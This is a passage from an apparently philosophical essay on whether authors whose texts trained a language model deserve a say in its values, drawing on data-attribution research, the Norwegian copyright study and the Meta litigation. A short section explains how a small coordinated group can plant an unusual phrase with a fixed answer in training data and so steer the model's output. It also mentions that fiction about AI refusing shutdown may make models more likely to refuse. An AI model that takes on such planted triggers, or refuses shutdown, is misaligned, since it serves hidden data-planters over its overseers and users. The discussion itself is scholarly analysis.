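The third novelist wrote about reconciliations that went badly, and her books had the largest effect. Without them, the model would recommend forgiveness more often. But she gets no vote on whether the advice should change, because only people whose books favoured the present advice get one. Any scheme that scores texts by how much they supported the model's current behaviour will tend to preserve that behaviour.

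The company could ignore the minus signs and give her half the votes. This treats influence in either direction as a contribution, which seems fairer, but it makes random errors matter more. Wang and colleagues warn that very small sources will have noisy scores, because training involves chance. An author whose books had no effect would still rarely score exactly zero, and if the sign were ignored, any other score would earn her votes. Replacing negative scores with zero would only halve the problem, since about half of these authors would score above zero by luck. Among millions of authors with tiny effects, these accidental votes could outnumber the votes that reflected real influence.

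An author can also influence a model in a direction she would hate. Suppose she wrote a novel to warn people about a computer that refuses to be switched off. The experiments on science fiction suggest that a story like this could make a model more likely to refuse. Her score for the refusal would then be positive, although she was warning against it. Worledge and colleagues make a related point about tracing misinformation. Some of the training texts that influenced a false answer may not support it, so you also have to check which ones say it.

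This might not count against giving her a vote. She would vote according to her current views, and someone whose warning had backfired might be especially keen to correct the model. But it shows that her score is a poor substitute for asking her. Even if her novel had a large influence on the model, the company couldn't say that her views were therefore already represented.

### Copying pays

Using scores as votes would also encourage people to copy their own work. Consider A and B alone. Each contains the same information, worth 6 points, so Shapley's rule gives each author 3. Now A's author enters her text twice. There are three identical items, and in every order the first to arrive earns all 6 points. Each item comes first in a third of the orders, so each is worth 2. A's author has two of them:

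A's share = 2 + 2 = 4

B's share = 2

She has gained a point, and B's author has lost one, though the model has learned nothing new. With nine copies she would have 5.4 points and B's author 0.6.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. An honest party supplied images of 0s and 8s. Another party supplied images of 2s and 8s, then entered the same images again under four more names. As the number of copies grew, the copier's total Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. When the experimenters changed how they measured a dataset's value, the two parties had equal totals however many copies there were.

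*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) found that the Banzhaf value and a modified Shapley value also resisted copying. But a method that stops authors from gaining money by copying may still let them gain voting power. Under the Banzhaf value, A and B start with 3 points each. When A's author adds a copy, each of the three items is worth 1.5 points, so her total is still 3 and she gains no money. But B's author drops to 1.5, so A's author's share of the points, which is what matters in a vote, rises from half to two thirds. Wang and colleagues say more generally that work on copying has looked at the values themselves and not at the ratios between them.

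The simplest remedy is to score each author's work as a whole, so that a second copy doesn't raise the score. This requires knowing who wrote what, and it stops working if people enter copies under false names. Some copying is also innocent. Fans have copied and quoted *Harry Potter* all over the internet, and a scheme that scored each website separately would give votes to the fans.

### Equality when nobody can measure

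Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar difficulty with moral competence, the ability to recognise and act on one's own interests and other people's. They argue that even if power should vary with competence, nobody can measure small differences between ordinary adults in a way the public could accept, and a low official rating would be humiliating. They therefore set a minimum level and treat everyone above it equally. They also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Experts can have more influence by persuading others, and our novelist should presumably use what she knows about families in the same way.

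The same reasoning applies to contribution. If nobody can defend a particular set of scores, the fairest rule for people who claim a say because they contributed may be one vote for each person whose work the company used. An author would only have to show that her work was in the training data, which the company could check from its records. The company might still require something like one published book, but only to limit the cost of verifying who people are, and our novelist has published eleven. If five million authors qualified, Ord's proof implies that her chance of deciding a close yes-or-no ballot couldn't be much lower than 1 in five million, and it might be a good deal higher. Even 1 in five million is about twice the chance that a voter in New Mexico had of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

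## Can authors claim together what none can claim alone?

The objection's conclusion is only that no single author has a claim based on contribution. Even if both premises are true, the company could owe authors as a group a say that it doesn't owe our novelist on her own. Premise 1 is plainly false when applied to all authors together, since a language model can't exist without text.

A group of authors might have a claim that none of its members has alone, because removing several works can matter even when removing any one of them doesn't. For example, works A and B each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but a company that drops both loses 6 of its 9 points. Parfit's sets of acts, which together do what no single act does, have the same structure.

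A more familiar kind of group claim just adds up tiny individual ones. If a bank overcharges ten million customers by a penny each, it owes each of them a penny and all of them together £100,000. American courts can let a few customers sue on behalf of the rest. Authors whose work is wholly replaceable need a different kind of claim, one that exists only for the group.

Under Premise 2, a group needs a more than negligible contribution to get a say, but even an enormous contribution doesn't automatically give it one. If authors as a group meet the condition, the company can no longer raise this objection to their claim, but they still need an argument that people who help to make a model should help to direct it.

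### No experiment can choose the group

Nick Vincent responded to Meta's 0.06% figure in April 2025 with an argument about groups. Anyone measuring what a model loses without some data must first decide how much to leave out, such as one book, one author's books or all fiction. Vincent accepts that some groupings work better than others for technical jobs like finding mislabelled data. But when the dispute is about consent, payment or law, he argues that no purely technical method can determine the right group size, because it depends on how well the people who made the data can coordinate and bargain.

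On this view, the 0.06% figure matters only if every author acts alone. At the other extreme, everyone in the world who has produced data would bargain as one body and get credit for all of the model's performance. Vincent thinks both extremes are unrealistic. He wants researchers to measure the value of data from firms, economic sectors and interest groups, and probably not from individual people or books.

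He is right that an experiment can't determine the group, because the experimenter has to choose it first. But his own test is better suited to bargaining than to deciding who deserves a say. Suppose the poets of one country have a strong union and those of another don't, and the two groups' poems changed the model equally. The first group can get more out of the company, but it's hard to see why it should also be entitled to more.

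### What whole classes of text add

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained to their government about AI training and asked for compensation. The culture ministry told the National Library to find out how much difference the publishers' material made. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library's researchers, working with two universities, trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch for the same number of steps. One used 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and the other used 82 billion words, including about 492,000 of their books and 47 million newspaper documents.

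The second model scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 tasks in Norwegian. The researchers also gave copies of the first model extra training on different parts of the publishers' material:

| Publishers' text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All of it, in a model trained from scratch | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
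| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

No experiment on one of these 47 million documents could have found its share of the 6.73% gain. The publishers can't be credited with all of that gain, because the researchers also added more text in other languages to the larger collection to keep the languages in proportion. They also trained each model only once.

The fiction result is awkward for our novelist, who belongs both to the publishers' authors, whose work improved the model, and to the novelists, whose 117,000 books made it slightly worse. However, the models were tested on tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions, and none of the tasks tested storytelling. The model with extra fiction also wrote more varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues want new tests of creative writing and understanding of plots. Apart from a test for social bias, the tasks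 had little to do with values. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which a model trained without most writing about AI made different choices, is better evidence that a class of text can affect a model's values.

A whole class of books can also be replaceable. Nonfiction added 3.22% on its own, but with newspapers already included it added only

6.52% − 6.37% = 0.15%

A company could therefore tell the writers of 360,000 nonfiction books what it told our novelist, that the model would be much the same without them. The difference may be partly noise, and the model in the combined run had less time to learn from each kind of text. Still, authors may be replaceable even as a group, because another group may have supplied the same thing.

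The publishers' material also made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English. The researchers suggest that extra text of any kind may bring diminishing returns, or that Mistral had already trained on similar material. They couldn't check the second explanation because the model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data. If it is right, both models in the comparison had trained on such work, one of them twice.

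Meta also tested books in groups. Alistair Barr and Pranav Dixit reported in Business Insider in April 2025 that the company had added whole classes of pirated books to Llama's training data and that scores on some benchmarks had improved. The record in the authors' lawsuit fits this account. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta downloaded Library Genesis in October 2022 to find out whether its books were worth training on, and planned to license them or similar works if they were. One of Meta's expert witnesses explained that books are good for teaching a model to handle long passages because they are "long but consistent". Any well-constructed novel fits that description, so a novel can have the quality Meta wanted and still be easy to replace. Meta tested whole classes of books when deciding what to train on, whereas the expert who called the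 effect meaningless had tested a single book.

### Estimating a group's effect

Retraining a model separately without each group that might make a claim would be too expensive, so a company would want to estimate each group's effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions estimate such effects. They made 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Many groups consisted of similar items, which are more likely than random ones to change a model together. They then retrained simple classifiers, leaving out one group at a time.

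The influence functions ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But they usually underestimated the effects, sometimes badly. So a company could use them to identify which groups had mattered most to a model of this kind, but it couldn't assume that a small score meant a small effect.

A simple example shows why the estimates are too low. Suppose a model learns a single number by averaging 100 texts, 25 of which say 1 and 75 of which say 0. The average is 0.25. Without the 25 texts it would be 0, so their true effect is 0.25. An influence function starts from the finished average and estimates that each of the 25 texts pulls it up by

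(1 − 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.0075

The 25 pulls add up to 0.1875, three quarters of the true effect. If 90 of the texts say 1, their true effect is 0.9, but each pull is only (1 − 0.9) ÷ 100 = 0.001, so the total is 0.09, a tenth of the true effect. The total falls short because each pull is calculated as if the rest of the group were still there, raising the average.

So the estimate is least accurate when a group supplied most of what the model learned about something, which is also when the group has its best case for a say. If nearly all the novels in a language come from forty writers, the sum of their individual scores could leave out most of their combined contribution.

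A bigger group doesn't always help a model more. Koh and colleagues also examined sentence pairs written by paid workers and found that the number of pairs a worker wrote didn't predict how much those pairs affected the model's performance. They leave open whether their findings hold for neural networks, and they construct artificial cases in which their estimate of a group's effect has the wrong sign.

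### Why one person's data is cheap

The price of one person's data can fall while the whole collection becomes more valuable, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean that the person's data is worth little. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen on platforms that buy personal data from their users. When a user shares her data, she also reveals something about people like her. Those people then have less left to protect, so they will accept a lower price for their own data.

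In their simplest example, a platform wants to predict one trait in each of two people. Each person's data is a noisy measurement of her own trait, and the traits may be correlated. "Information" is how much the data reduces the platform's average squared error, summed over both people. Suppose each person loses 1 for every unit of information the platform gains about her, and the platform pays just enough to get her to share. The formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues then give these results:

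| | Traits unrelated | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Information if one person shares | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Payment if one person shares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Information if both share | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Total payment if both share | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With highly correlated traits, the platform pays less for both people's data than it would for one person's, and it learns more. The effect grows with the number of people. If n people all have exactly the same trait, the general formula gives each of them

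1 ÷ [n × (n + 1)]

With a thousand people, that is about a millionth each and about a thousandth for all of them together. But the platform's total information is about 999, close to the maximum of 1,000.

A published novel isn't private, so the example doesn't apply exactly to authors. The users' price falls because they have little privacy left to protect, whereas an author's falls because the company has little left to learn. But in both cases the data overlaps, so each addition is worth less than the one before. Zuckerberg could therefore be right that creators overestimate what their own content would sell for, but we could infer almost nothing from that about what creators' content is worth in total.

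In the economists' model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The economists propose an intermediary that would process the shared data so that it revealed nothing about people who hadn't shared theirs. An author can't use that remedy, because nobody can remove from other people's novels everything they have in common with hers.

### Pricing the labour instead

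Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, avoid overlap by pricing the work of writing the text. They ask what a company would pay people to write the same amount of coherent text from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

cost = (words ÷ 30 ÷ 60) × $3.85

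A 70,000-word novel comes to $150, and our novelist's 1.1 million words, which took her thirty years, come to about $2,350. The researchers chose low figures on purpose. Under their method, the *Encyclopædia Britannica* comes to $85,560, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

Even at these rates, they estimate that the text for each of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For eight of the ten companies they examined, the bill would exceed a tenth of a year's revenue.

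This method credits both A and B because both did the work, even though either could replace the other. It could also change who has the most power. The company got at least half the credit when we included it in the Shapley calculation. Dividing credit by cost at Kandpal and Raffel's ratios would instead give the writers between 91% and 99.9%.

But cost is a poor measure of contribution. If a thousand people spent a year typing nonsense, their text would cost as much to produce as a library of the same length. The novelist also wrote for readers, who may already have paid her for her work. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that people learn from published work all the time without owing its authors anything. An engineer might read a blog post about a programming language, use it to make her employer's software much faster and get a raise, and nobody would say she owes the blogger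 a share of the raise.

Judge Chhabria rejected a similar comparison with schoolchildren in the case against Meta, because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little effort. His reasoning answers the objection as it applies to authors' earnings. It doesn't explain why the work of writing should give anyone control over a model's advice, and Kandpal and Raffel argue only for payment.

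### Power over a model, and a right to it

A group might get a say without proving that it deserves one. In 2019, Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated "data strikes", in which users withhold or delete their data to make a company's recommendations worse. They found that the strikes could work if enough people took part. A newspaper can strike by withholding tomorrow's reports, which nobody else has. Our novelist has less to withhold, since her eleven books are already in the training data and in pirate libraries. Novelists could refuse to license new books, but a company with a large enough stock of old ones might not mind.

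People can also add text. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied groups whose members agree to change their own data in the same way. The researchers trained more than two thousand small language models to identify skills in freelancers' CVs, and found that a very small fraction of the freelancers could significantly control the result. The groups succeeded by giving the model an unusual signal to learn from.

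We can see why with a model that simply learns how often each answer follows a given phrase. Suppose one text in a hundred million contains a certain odd phrase, followed by various answers. A group then writes one text in every million, always putting the same answer after the phrase. The model will give the group's answer about

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

of the time. Now suppose the group tries to change the answer to a common question, which one text in ten thousand already discusses, with 20% of those texts recommending forgiveness. If every text from the group recommends it too, the figure rises only to 20.8%. A small group can take over a corner of the model that hardly anyone else has written about, but it can't easily change the advice most people get about their fathers.

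Neither method establishes a right. A company might give in to a strike because it needs the data, just as it might give in to a blackmailer. If influence alone earned people a say, a few hundred spammers who planted the same odd phrase would have a better claim than most novelists. Authors whose books are all in pirate libraries can withhold almost nothing, but the piracy doesn't take away any right they have.

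The Norwegian project shows that rights-holders can have power over a model's release even when their text has little influence on its performance. After seeing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements under which the library had used their newspapers, which stopped the researchers from releasing their models. The researchers removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained again, and the new models performed about as well as the old ones. The rights-holders could block the release because they had agreements to rely on.

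### Which group counts?

Our novelist belongs to many groups, including novelists, people who have written about fathers, people who write in English and everyone who has ever posted anything online. Whether her group made a difference to the model depends on how large it is, and her supporters and the company can each choose a group that suits their case. If any group will do, the argument also works for someone who contributed only a comma, since that person belongs to the group of everyone who has posted online.

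The group could instead be defined by the decision at issue. For advice about estranged fathers, it would be the people whose writing gave the model its present way of answering. This would prevent anyone from choosing a group because it suits their claim, and researchers could in principle test who belongs by removing texts from the training data. But the membership would change with every question, and in this case it would include advice columnists, clergy who put their sermons online and thousands of people who described their own fathers on forums. Novelists would have no special place in the group, and those who wrote only about spies might not belong at all.

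Alternatively, authors could form an organisation to make the claim on its members' behalf. That would settle who belongs to the group but, like Vincent's test, it would favour writers who already have time, money and a trade body.

Or we could accept the widest group. Almost everyone with an internet connection has probably written something that a company has trained on, so the claim would belong to nearly all of humanity. Chan and colleagues reach roughly this position, with trustees who answer to the public. Our novelist would then have the same claim as a neighbour who has posted a few restaurant reviews. The people consulted would also be nearly the same as those the model affects, but would exclude anyone who has never written anything online, such as young children and many of the very poor. If the aim is to include everybody, being affected by the model is a better basis for a say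 than having contributed to it.

The wide claim still weakens a company's argument that it should choose the model's values because it built the model. If the model also depends on what hundreds of millions of people wrote, the company isn't its only maker and needs another reason to decide alone. This reply doesn't favour authors over anyone else.

Authors have a better chance of a distinct claim when their group is small enough to identify and hard to replace. Writers in a language with few published books are an example, because a company can't easily find the same material elsewhere and a national library or writers' union may already know who they are. It is much easier to identify novelists in English than to justify a distinct claim for them as a group, because so many other people have written about the same subjects in the same language.

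### What can one member demand?

Even if the company concedes that novelists have a claim, it can still tell our novelist that the claim belongs to novelists as a group and not to her. Many things that belong to a group can't be divided among its members. For example, a country may have the right to govern itself without any citizen having a right to govern a small piece of it.

The group could vote on the model's values, elect a representative, or have a person or body appointed to speak for it. A class action is closest to appointment, because the named plaintiffs speak for people who never voted for them and may not know about the case. The thirteen authors who sued Meta wanted to represent all owners of copyrighted works that Meta had used to train Llama. At Meta's request, the court ruled on the thirteen authors' own claims first, so the decision binds only them.

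Having a representative speak for a group may be enough when the group wants money, because nearly every member wants more. It is less satisfactory for values, because novelists disagree about them. One has written three books in which forgiving a father saves the family, and another has written three in which it ruins everyone. Novelists as a group have no view about what a model should advise until some procedure produces one. If the procedure leaves out most of them, it produces only the view of those who were asked.

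This gives our novelist a claim against the other novelists to take part on fair terms in deciding what they say as a group. Only the group has a claim against the company. But if the group's decision affects the model, she has a recognised, though indirect, part in deciding the model's values. The company could reply that she has this part because she is a member, not because her own contribution was large enough. That is true, but she is a member only because she contributed. So the objection rules out a say based on the size of her contribution taken alone, but not every say that an individual might get by contributing.

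A vote on each question can go wrong even if everybody takes part. Suppose three novelists vote on whether the model should give its opinion when asked, whether its opinion should favour forgiveness, and whether it should therefore recommend forgiveness to people who ask:

| | Give an opinion? | Favour forgiveness? | Recommend it when asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novelist | yes | yes | yes |
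| Second novelist | yes | no | no |
| Third novelist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each novelist's views are consistent, but the majority views on each question combine into a model that gives its opinion, favours forgiveness and doesn't recommend forgiveness. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is a reason for novelists to elect a few people who can discuss the questions together and produce a coherent answer, instead of voting on each disposition separately. Our novelist would then vote for a representative.

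She would also need a vote in the right organisation. Meta had approached publishers for licences, although individual authors held most of the rights. A body that negotiates for publishers might accept a good fee and give up any say over the model's values, since its members sell books rather than write them. Authors who want a say as a group can't assume that the organisation that collects their money should also represent them.
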